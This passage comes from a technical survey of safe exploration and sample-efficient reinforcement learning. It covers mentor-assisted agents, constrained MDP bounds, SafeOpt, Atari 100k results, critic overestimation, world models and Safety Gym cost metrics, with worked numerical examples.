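Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor and stops handing over control. The mentor has to be safe but need not be good at the task or recognise every danger. People avoid many disastrous sequences of actions because they never think of them, so a mentor who demonstrates may give more protection than one who only vetoes the agent's actions. However, Mentee is an idealisation, since it keeps a probability for every computable world.

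Access to a mentor also does not guarantee safety if the agent is to become independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) divide the possible situations into many narrow sections and let the safe action vary independently between them. An agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps never learns the safe action for most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. In the worst case, a catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor would never cause one.

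To rule this out, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples. They also assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, π_m is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. If the mentor showed the robot what to do in state s′, taking the same action in a nearby state s is almost as safe as asking the mentor again.

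The algorithm keeps a list of states in which it asked for help, together with the mentor's answers. When its learned policy proposes an action, it looks for the nearest listed state in which the mentor chose that action. If this state is too far away, the robot asks and does as the mentor does. Otherwise it follows its own policy, with an occasional random question to improve it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in worlds with irreversible actions. Over T steps, both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow roughly as

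T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The share of steps with a question therefore shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, a robot with a one-dimensional state would ask on about 3% of its first million steps. For an arm with seven joint positions and seven velocities, n is 14 and the figure is 63%. Getting it down to 1% would take 10⁶⁰ steps.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues consider the algorithm unready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and it assumes that the robot observes its state completely. They expect that demonstrations collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks the mentor. On a physical robot, the mentor must also answer before the robot acts, and a person can't reply in time to an arm that makes ten decisions a second.

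### What a known safe policy buys

A robot with nobody to ask may still know one safe policy. In the plug task, an arm that holds the plug above the socket never presses too hard, although it never succeeds either. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a policy helps in a CMDP, where the expected cost per trial must stay within a budget. If the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is below the budget, and knows that cost, then with high probability every policy it runs while learning stays within the budget. The total reward it loses over K trials grows only as √K, as it does without constraints.

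At first the learner repeats the safe policy and records what happens. From the records it computes two deliberately biased estimates for each state and action:

optimistic reward = average observed reward + a√(Z/N)

pessimistic cost = average observed cost + b√(Z/N)

N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step, Z is a logarithmic term, and a and b are constants. Once the pessimistic cost of the safe policy is far enough below the budget, the learner runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

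The learner has to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. If it were optimistic about cost, it would treat a hard push it had never tried as harmless and might crack the socket. If it were pessimistic about reward, it would rate every untried push below hovering, so the arm would never stop hovering.

Caution about cost may also exclude the best policy for a long time, so the reward bonus must be large enough to keep the learner exploring among the policies that remain. For the problem with 66 states and 20 steps from the previous section, with a budget of 0.5 and a safe policy with zero cost, the constants in the proof are b = 1,321 and a = 161b. The learner may leave the safe policy only when that policy's pessimistic cost falls below 0.25, which takes more than ten billion trials. At 30 seconds per trial, the arm would hover for over 9,000 years before its first push. The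 theorem shows that learning without violations is possible, but no robot could follow the algorithm with these constants.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for a learner that knows how much of the budget some safe policy would use but not the policy itself. The total excess over the budget stays below a constant however many trials the robot runs, whereas under earlier algorithms it could grow with the square root of the number of trials. Because trials below the budget offset trials above it, a small total does not mean that every trial was safe.

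Even "zero violation" can allow damage here, because the budget limits only the expected cost. A policy that crushes the socket once in a hundred trials can stay within that budget throughout learning.

### The price of a strict budget

A learner may also break the budget along the way and deliver a safe policy only at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, found how many trials this takes. If the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, the number is of order

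SAH³/ε²

which is the same as without any safety constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, it is of order

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors. The quantity ζ is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy, so it measures how far below the budget a policy's expected cost can be. If the budget is 0.5 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 0, then ζ = 0.5.

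The ratio of the two bounds is H²/ζ². For H = 20 and ζ = 0.5, it is 400/0.25 = 1,600. If the hidden constants were equal, a task that took eight days with small violations allowed would take 35 years if no violations were allowed. If even the safest policy had a cost of 0.4, ζ would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 40,000.

The extra trials come from a safety margin. To be sure of meeting the budget despite errors in its estimates, the learner aims for a budget smaller by Δ. Running the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of trials would lower the expected cost by that amount, and each of those trials loses at most H in reward, so the margin reduces average reward by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to ε/2, Δ can be no larger than ζε/(2H). With ε = 0.2, that is 0.0025, or one violating step in 400 trials, and the learner has to estimate expected cost about that accurately. Because the number of trials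 grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, replacing ε by ζε/(2H) in the first bound gives the second, apart from a factor of four. Known lower bounds match both results up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm could not avoid the extra trials in the worst case.

Neither bound protects the robot during learning. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs so that it will explore, whereas Liu, Zhou and colleagues overestimate them when they know a safe policy. It returns a mixture of all the policies it has used, and the robot picks one at random for each trial. The mixture meets the budget on average, but some of the early policies may exceed it.

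| Result | What the learner knows in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, zero violation | A safe policy and its cost | The expected cost of every policy used while learning |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, bounded violation | The cost of some safe policy | The total excess over all trials, after offsetting |
| Liu, Li and Yang, small violations allowed | The cost of each action in each state | The returned policy, to within ε of the budget |
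| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | The same, and ζ | The returned policy, with no excess |

Adding more limits requires few extra samples by comparison. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) allows small violations and finds that the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits. By its formula, the 66-state problem needs about 24% more samples with 100 limits than with one, for a 5% chance of failure.

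### How a safe region grows

Averages are of little use when a single bad trial can wreck the robot. Another line of work keeps every trial safe by starting from settings known to be safe and moving outwards. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. SafeOpt chooses a setting x, such as a controller's gain, and observes a noisy measurement of its performance f(x). The true performance must never fall below a threshold h.

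SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and a margin of error for every setting from the results of similar ones. It also assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the margin of error at a safe setting x, another setting x′ is safe whenever

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two. For a limit on force, the same rule applies upside down, with the upper end of the margin and a maximum instead of a minimum.

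Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an arm may press with at most 20 newtons and an engineer wants to know how fast it can insert a plug. The true peak force is 3 newtons plus 1 for every millimetre per second. The learner is not given this formula, only the fact that the force changes by at most 2 newtons per mm/s, but it can measure the force to within 1 newton by repeating trials. It starts at 5 mm/s, a speed known to be safe, and finds that the force is at most 9 newtons. That leaves 11 newtons to spare, so every speed up to 5 + 11/2 = 10.5 mm/s is safe. At 10.5 mm/s the force is at most 14.5 newtons, which extends the safe range to 13.25 mm/s, and the next test extends it to about 14.6 mm/s.

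Each test halves the remaining distance to 16 mm/s, but measurement error keeps the learner from getting past that speed, although the true limit is 17. The learner can fall further short if the safe settings are not all connected. If vibration pushed the force above 20 newtons between 17 and 25 mm/s but not at higher speeds, the learner could never reach the safe speeds above 25. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests nothing unsafe and comes within ε of the best setting it can reach safely.

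SafeOpt must learn both where the safe region ends and where performance is best. In each round, it lists the safe settings that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe region. It then tests the most uncertain setting from the two lists combined.

Optimism about reward is not enough for safe exploration, because the learner may have to test actions it knows are worse to show that a better one is safe. For example, the plug might go in 80% of the time at 5 mm/s, 60% of the time between 8 and 13.5 mm/s because the pins bounce, and 95% of the time at 14 mm/s. A learner that already knows about the bouncing has no reward-based reason to test 10.5 or 13.25 mm/s, but only those tests can show that 14 mm/s is safe. In ordinary exploration, the learner could test 14 mm/s directly.

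*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied SafeOpt to a flying robot with four rotors. The algorithm started from a safe but poorly performing controller and improved it in flight without human intervention. A follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), used a commercial drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. One controller in the paper has two parameters, which set how aggressively the drone corrects its position and how strongly it damps its speed. Choosing the next pair to test took a laptop less than a second.

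These flights show that the method can work on hardware when there are few parameters to tune. The number of tests that Sui and colleagues' theorem requires grows with the number of settings the learner can reach. Ten values for each of two parameters give 100 settings, but each additional parameter multiplies that number by ten, and a neural network has many parameters.

SafeOpt also treats each test as a separate choice, with no state carried over from the last one. But a rover cannot jump between places on a map, and a safe place is no use if the only way out is dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore combines the growing safe region with Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of return, and tests the result on a rover exploring an unknown map. Its guarantee covers only worlds where actions have predictable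 results. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand. It counts a state as safe only if the state is harmless, the robot can reach it without passing through danger, and the robot can get back to the starting region however its actions turn out. The method was tested in simulation and on a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. The theory assumes the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action, including how often it will skid.

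### When the assumptions are wrong

The plug example depends on the learner knowing how fast the force can change. If it assumed a maximum of 0.5 newtons per mm/s, half the true rate, the first measurement would appear to certify every speed up to 27 mm/s, where the force is 30 newtons. The second speed tested could then cause a violation. Overestimating the constant is safe but slows learning. With a constant of 4, the learner needs nine tests to certify speeds within 1 mm/s of its limit, compared with four when the constant is 2. Contact makes the constant harder to choose, because the force on a plug can jump from zero to many newtons within a fraction of a millimetre.

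*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) criticises earlier methods for adding this constant as another critical hyperparameter, and its method uses only the Gaussian process. Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can also certify a setting as safe without the constant when the lower end of the setting's predicted range is above the threshold. Safety then depends more on the margins of error being right.

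The margins that the theorem prescribes are enormous. Sui and colleagues set their half-width to √β standard deviations, with

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

where B bounds the complexity of f, γ measures how much t tests can reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. After ten tests, with δ = 5% and γ = 1, the half-width is more than 200 standard deviations. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious margins slow the algorithm considerably. An engineer who narrows them to make progress no longer has the theorem's guarantee and depends on the model fitting the robot. And the 5% applies to each robot's whole learning run, so if 1,000 robots learned separately, as many as 50 on average could break the limit without contradicting the theorem.

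A correct calculation can also fail to prevent harm if the defined costs leave that harm out. Liu, Li and Yang assume that the learner knows the cost of every action, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues let it estimate costs from noisy readings, but in both cases somebody has decided what counts as a cost. An arm whose only limit is the force at its wrist can keep within that limit and still drag a cable off the bench. The algorithm of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues learns only from what a mentor does, without observing rewards or costs, so nobody has to define a cost. But it also copies the mentor's mistakes, so if the mentor tends to drag the cable, the arm will learn to do the same.

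## Cutting the number of trials on simulated benchmarks

Benchmarks measure how much experience a method needs on particular tasks, rather than in the worst case, and that amount has fallen steeply. In 2015, the program DQN learned from 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 39 days of play, and came close to a human tester's score in the median game. In 2021, another program beat the tester's score after 400,000 frames, less than two hours of play.

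### The Atari record

Kaiser and colleagues set the terms of the comparison in 2019 with a test that researchers now call Atari 100k. It allows a program 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. Since every game counts points differently, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(program − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. The reference is a professional games tester with about two hours of practice, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a program called BBF.

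The table combines their figures with those of three other papers. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero and compared it with DQN. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved on EfficientZero. The newest of the three is *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

| Program | Frames per game | Mean | Median | Main idea |
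|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.96 | Deep network with a replay buffer |
| SimPLe (2019) | 400,000 | 0.44 | 0.14 | Practice in a learned copy of the game |
| Data-efficient Rainbow (2019) | 400,000 | 0.35 | 0.19 | An older program with new settings |
| DrQ (2020) | 400,000 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Randomly shifted images |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 1.90 | 1.16 | Searching ahead in a world model |
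| DreamerV3 (2023) | 400,000 | 1.12 | 0.49 | Practice in a compact world model |
| SR-SPR (2023) | 400,000 | 1.27 | 0.69 | Many updates with network resets |
| BBF (2023) | 400,000 | 2.25 | 0.92 | The same with a larger network |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 400,000 | 2.43 | 1.29 | Better search and value estimates |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | 400,000 | 1.80 | 1.05 | Limits on overestimation |

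Papers report slightly different scores for the older programs. For example, *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) gives SimPLe a mean score of 0.33 instead of 0.44.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined several improvements to DQN. SimPLe, the program of Kaiser and colleagues, beat Rainbow even when Rainbow had twice as many decisions to learn from. But other researchers soon obtained a higher median score than SimPLe's just by changing Rainbow's settings, so some of SimPLe's advantage had come from being compared with a poorly tuned version of Rainbow.

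EfficientZero V2's record appears to have held since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called it the state of the art, and the 2026 program scores lower on both averages. The program's interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, is 1.07, compared with 1.045 for BBF, but that comparison omits EfficientZero V2, whose published game scores give an IQM of about 1.26.

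A program can average above 1 without playing every game as well as a person. EfficientZero V2 beats the tester in 15 of the 26 games. It scores nearly 14 times the human reference in Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, and zero in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. Breakout and Demon Attack together add about 1.0 to its mean. The tester is also a modest standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that programs remain far below human world records.

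### Learning more from each step

Much of the improvement came from reusing old data more often. DQN made one update for every four steps, while data-efficient Rainbow made one per step, BBF eight and SR-SPR up to sixteen. Replay also became more selective, with Rainbow drawing a stored step more often if the critic had predicted it badly.

A network trained many times on the same few images can memorise them and still misjudge the next one. DrQ counters this by shifting each stored image by a few pixels before each use, so the network no longer trains on exactly the same picture twice. The plug and the socket move together, so the right action stays the same. This change gave DrQ almost twice SimPLe's median score without a world model.

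Another remedy is to give the network more to learn from each step. In SR-SPR and BBF, the network also predicts its own internal summary of the images that will follow a series of actions. These predictions provide a training signal at every step, even if the reward arrives only at the end. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF did substantially worse without this extra task. EfficientZero uses a very similar task.

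One remedy is to erase part of the network periodically. Nikishin and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks tend to overfit their earliest experience, which hampers later learning. They periodically replaced the weights in the last layers with random values but kept the replay buffer, so the network could relearn from all the experience collected so far. BBF does this every 40,000 updates and also moves the weights in its image-processing layers halfway towards random values. At eight updates per step, it resets every five and a half minutes of play.

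After each reset, BBF adds up ten real rewards for each target, then reduces that number to three over the next 10,000 updates. Learning is faster with ten rewards but more accurate in the long run with three. Over the same updates, BBF raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997, so the rewards that matter lie within about 33 decisions at first and about 333 later.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* offers a more selective method. As updates per step rose from one to four, a few weights in some layers grew much larger than the rest. The 2026 program detects this imbalance and resets only the affected layers. Selective resets could matter on a robot, because a policy that has just lost part of its network may act erratically until it recovers, which in a game only lowers the score by a few points.

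### Why critics overestimate

Extra updates have a second danger, which comes from the critic. Suppose the plug rests on the rim of the socket and the arm has six possible actions, each with a true value of 0.50. The critic's estimate for each action is either 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low, with equal probability, so the errors cancel out on average.

But the learner acts on the highest of the six estimates, which is 0.60 unless all six errors are downward, a 1 in 64 chance. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.597, and the target for the previous step is almost 0.10 too high. The critic makes new errors at that step, and choosing the highest estimate again adds nearly another 0.10. With γ = 0.99, the estimates six steps back average 1.03, although no trial can earn more than 1. Methods for continuous movement don't compute an explicit maximum, but a policy that follows the critic has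 much the same effect.

Real results eventually correct these errors when the robot tries an overrated action and earns less reward than the critic predicted. But if the learner makes twenty updates per step, an inflated estimate can spread through many earlier states before the next real result arrives.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* works out an extreme case. After a rewarded action, the network raises its estimate for that action, and usually also for the same action in the next, similar-looking state. If the learner keeps replaying this one step and always picks the same action next, each update in effect computes

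Q ← r + γQ

which settles at r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 turns into an estimated value of 100. The 2026 program blocks the loop by forbidding the learner to choose the same action when it computes the target for a rewarded step.

The more common precaution is to use the lower of two critics' estimates. If the critics are independent, an action in the plug example looks too good only when both err upwards, and the average maximum falls from 0.597 to 0.564. Using the lowest of three estimates reduces it to 0.510. Using the lowest of four reduces it to 0.464, which is too low, and a learner that underrates every action may never try a good one.

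Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, proved that the average error falls in this way as the minimum covers more critics. Their method, REDQ, trains ten critics but picks two at random for each target. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target is

y = r + γ min(Q̄ᵢ(s′, a′), Q̄ⱼ(s′, a′))

where i and j are the two critics. The policy follows the average of all ten. The number of critics in the minimum controls the average error, while a larger ensemble reduces the random variation without changing that average.

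This allowed REDQ to make 20 updates per step on four simulated walking and hopping tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried 20 updates with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method that uses two critics. SAC learned poorly on the two hardest tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The errors in its value estimates varied widely between actions, which does more harm than a uniform error, since that wouldn't change which action ranks highest. REDQ with an additional network that learned useful features reached a score of 5,000 on both tasks in about a seventh of the steps that ordinary SAC needed.

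Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about caution in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. Their method, BRO, uses critics with about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, and regularises them to keep them from fitting the data too closely. It rescales the signals after each layer, shrinks the weights slightly at every update and periodically resets the networks. With this regularisation, BRO performed better when it averaged its two critics' estimates than when it took the lower one.

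The two findings are compatible if a cautious minimum is mainly a remedy for badly behaved networks. Nauman and colleagues compared their regularised critic network with an ordinary one inside the same algorithm on simulated dogs, which are hard to control. The dogs scored 764 with the regularised critic, whose estimates averaged 58, and 167 with the ordinary critic, whose estimates averaged 120,000. Enlarging the policy network brought no benefit.

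### Practising in a world model

A world model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. Suppose that a model of the plug task has a 1% chance at each step of predicting something impossible, such as the plug passing through the rim, and that all later predictions build on the mistake. An imagined trial of 190 steps then has only a 15% chance of being free of such errors, while a five-step sequence has a 95% chance. The learner can instead practice on 38 five-step sequences, each starting from a different recorded state, and get the same 190 steps with far fewer of them affected by these errors.

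Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a method called MBPO on this idea. They also derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below the return estimated from k-step imagined sequences:

shortfall ≤ 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, ε_m is the model's error per step, and ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data. Longer sequences reduce the first two terms because they include more of the current policy's behaviour, but they increase the third. Going from k to k + 1 steps improves the limit only while ε_m is smaller than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99 and a model error equal to 95% of the policy change, the best length is about five or six steps. If the model error exceeds the policy change, the limit is best when the model is not used at all.

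Janner and colleagues first analysed model error under worst-case assumptions about the effect of a changing policy, and this analysis never justified using a model. They then measured the errors of trained models and found that models trained on more data were also more accurate under new policies, which justified using short sequences of imagined steps. MBPO trains several models and picks one at random for each imagined step, so the policy cannot rely on the errors of any single model.

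MBPO's savings may not come from its world model alone, because it also makes 20 to 40 updates per step, where SAC makes one. REDQ has no world model, but with 20 updates per step it did slightly better than MBPO overall on the same four tasks. At least on these tasks, frequent updates with a stable critic could replace the model.

Later world models mostly predict a compact internal state instead of the next image, so they don't have to generate every pixel. The Dreamer programs train a policy on imagined sequences of these states, and researchers have also tried the approach on physical robots. DreamerV3's imagined sequences are 15 steps long, which Wang and colleagues suspect is long enough for errors to build up. *Simulus* (2025) was the first program of this kind whose median Atari score reached the human reference without searching ahead during play.

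TD-MPC2 uses its model to plan every movement. It simulates many short sequences of actions and scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to a critic's estimate of the rewards that follow. It then performs the first action of the best sequence and plans again. EfficientZero V2 also plans, but concentrates on a few promising branches of a search tree. It predicts 32 internal states per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2.

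EfficientZero V2 also uses its search to correct old data. Recorded rewards show how well an old policy did, but the current policy might do much better from the same state. The program therefore searches from the old state with the current policy and model, and uses the result as the critic's new target. Early in training and for fresh data, it uses the recorded rewards instead, because the model is still unreliable in those cases.

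Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 20 simulated control tasks, using readings of positions and speeds and at most 100,000 steps per task. TD-MPC2 averaged 741 points out of a possible 1,000, EfficientZero V2 723, SAC 552 and DreamerV3 517. When learning from images, with up to 200,000 steps, EfficientZero V2 averaged 726, DreamerV3 499 and an improved version of DrQ 410. A world model does not guarantee efficiency, since SAC, which has none, beat DreamerV3 on the first set of tasks.

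### What the savings cost in computation

Most of these methods reduce robot time by using more computation. For every environment step, REDQ makes 200 critic updates, twenty for each of its ten critics, while ordinary SAC makes two. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tries to reduce this computation by shrinking the ensemble. Methods that use world models, such as MBPO, also require a lot of computation. According to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020), MBPO makes 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that MBPO took about 75% longer to run than REDQ.

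Nauman and colleagues compared two uses of computation, enlarging the critic and making more updates per step. They combined critics of five sizes, from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, with five update ratios between 1 and 15. The largest critic with one update per step clearly outperformed a small critic with fifteen. It also trained in a third of the time, because a graphics processor (GPU) can do much of a large network's work in parallel, whereas updates must run one after another. The benefit of size levelled off at about 5 million parameters.

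On the hardest dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO, which also ran about 25% faster. A version of BRO with two updates per step instead of ten matched TD-MPC2's sample efficiency over 40 tasks and took no longer to train than SAC, so better sample efficiency does not always require more training time.

Enlarging a network can also worsen its performance. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network about five times larger without changing anything else. Its IQM on Atari 100k fell from 0.84 to 0.72, and training took 14 times as much computation. When they instead trained five networks of the original size and averaged their estimates, the IQM rose to 0.96 with about eight times the computation, but the ensemble beat a single BBF in only 15 of the 26 games.

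All these runs used two updates per step to save money. In tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, BBF with eight updates per step reached an IQM of 1.045, using about four times as much computation as with two. More updates therefore look like a better use of computation than an ensemble. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to benefit from extra updates too, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

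With eight updates per step, BBF takes ten hours on half of a high-end GPU to learn from 111 minutes of play. A robot cannot pause the world while it learns, so it would have to learn between trials or use enough hardware to run the updates in real time.

### Comparing programs with people

The Atari tester and the programs had similar amounts of practice, but the tester also had a lifetime of experience. People know that balls bounce, ladders can be climbed and keys open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, altered a simple game to hide clues that draw on this knowledge. People then took more than twenty minutes to finish it, up from about two.

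Familiar pictures explain only part of this advantage. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with 32 people who learned unfamiliar games in which coloured shapes replaced all recognisable objects. The people had to work out which shape was a key and which was an enemy. They solved 75% of the levels, with one minute for each.

A descendant of DQN solved 28%, even though Botos and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for each game and trained the program separately on every level. Both this program and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to get their first win. The Atari test may thus hide how slowly these programs begin to learn, because it compares scores only after two hours of practice.

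People still knew that games have rules, obstacles and goals. Botos and colleagues also tested a program that started with a hand-written set of possible rules and worked out which ones applied. It solved 64% of the levels and came much closer to human learning speed. The best of eight reasoning models (language models that write out their thoughts before acting) solved 65%. None of these models had trained on the games, and most needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time.

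The reasoning models had advantages of their own, since they had learned from vast amounts of text and received each object's position in words, along with a general description of how such games work. *Tycho* (2026) reports that, on the levels it completed in ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, one agent built around a language model needed only 57% of the human baseline's actions. This result still makes it hard to argue that machines inevitably need more trials than people. Programs that start without prior knowledge do need more, and that missing knowledge accounts for much of the difference.

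### What the benchmarks leave out

Published step counts usually omit the experience used to design the method. Nauman and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents while developing BRO. If each took the standard million steps, a robot making ten decisions a second would need about 48 years to collect the same amount of experience. An engineer who reuses the finished method does not have to repeat this work unless its settings do not suit the robot.

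Repeated tuning can also fit a method too closely to its benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running BBF on 29 Atari games outside the usual 26. Both BBF and DQN scored lower there, and BBF again roughly matched DQN with one five-hundredth of the data. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more in the new games. This is good evidence that the improvements carry over to other Atari games, but weaker evidence that they carry over to robot arms, which differ far more from the benchmark games.

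The 26 games are also relatively easy. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that they require no advanced exploration or memory. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses 200 million frames for a more challenging set of games. The ranking of methods can also change with the amount of data. SR-SPR clearly outperformed the same program without network resets at 100,000 steps, but its lead had faded by a million steps.

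A game also provides its own reward, a score that is always available and correct. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes how many programs simplify this score by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. On a robot, somebody has to watch every trial or build a detector that checks, for example, whether a plug is properly seated, and the robot learns the wrong behaviour if the detector is faulty.

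The usual test also executes every action exactly and without delay. Some researchers make it less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one a quarter of the time. BBF did about as well with sticky actions as without them, which is encouraging, but a physical robot's delay affects every action.

Finally, simulated robots can be reset instantly and aren't damaged by falls. A method that reaches 5,000 points in 150,000 steps gets the same credit whether the humanoid fell 10 times or 10,000 times during training.

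## Counting harm during training on simulated benchmarks

Safety benchmarks record both how much reward a robot earns and how often it does something dangerous. The best known is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to move around without touching certain things. OpenAI's stated ideal was a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. On many such tasks, algorithms can now learn to stay within the safety limits by the end of training, but they often break those limits many times before then.

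### What the benchmarks measure

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe Safety Gym's three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box to a target. It must also avoid hazards (danger zones on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout changes at random in every trial, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

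Three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities combine to make 18 constrained tasks. Each step scores 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. A trial lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy passes if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per trial. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 trials, so a robot that averaged 25 unsafe steps per trial throughout training would still take 250,000 in total. Doggo trains ten times as long, so at the same rate it would take 2.5 million.

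Counting only the final policy's unsafe steps can also miss unsafe behavior early in training. In an invented example, a robot that averages 45 unsafe steps per trial in the first half of its training and 5 in the second half could finish with the same count as one that averages 5 throughout.

| Measure | 45, then 5 | 5 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost per trial | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe steps in 10,000 trials | 250,000 | 50,000 |
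| Cost rate (unsafe steps divided by all steps) | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Total excess, with offsetting | 0 | 0 |
| Average overshoot, as a share of the budget | 0.4 | 0 |

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate because it includes everything that happened during training. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) lets safe trials offset unsafe ones, so the first robot's excess disappears. *CRAX* (2026), a newer and much faster benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, counts only the overshoot. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many comparisons use only the final policy's reward and cost, which don't distinguish these two robots.

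### A penalty that follows the violations

A designer can discourage dangerous behavior by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* on a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of violation, the ant's total violation was still very high. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

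Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They look for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where J_r is the expected reward per trial, J_c the expected cost and d the budget. The policy changes to increase this expression. After each batch of trials, the multiplier changes too:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.01, the budget is 25 and the last batch averaged 40 unsafe steps per trial. The multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.65. If a shortcut through a hazard earns 3 more points of reward and takes five unsafe steps, its net value falls from 0.5 to −0.25, so the policy begins to avoid it.

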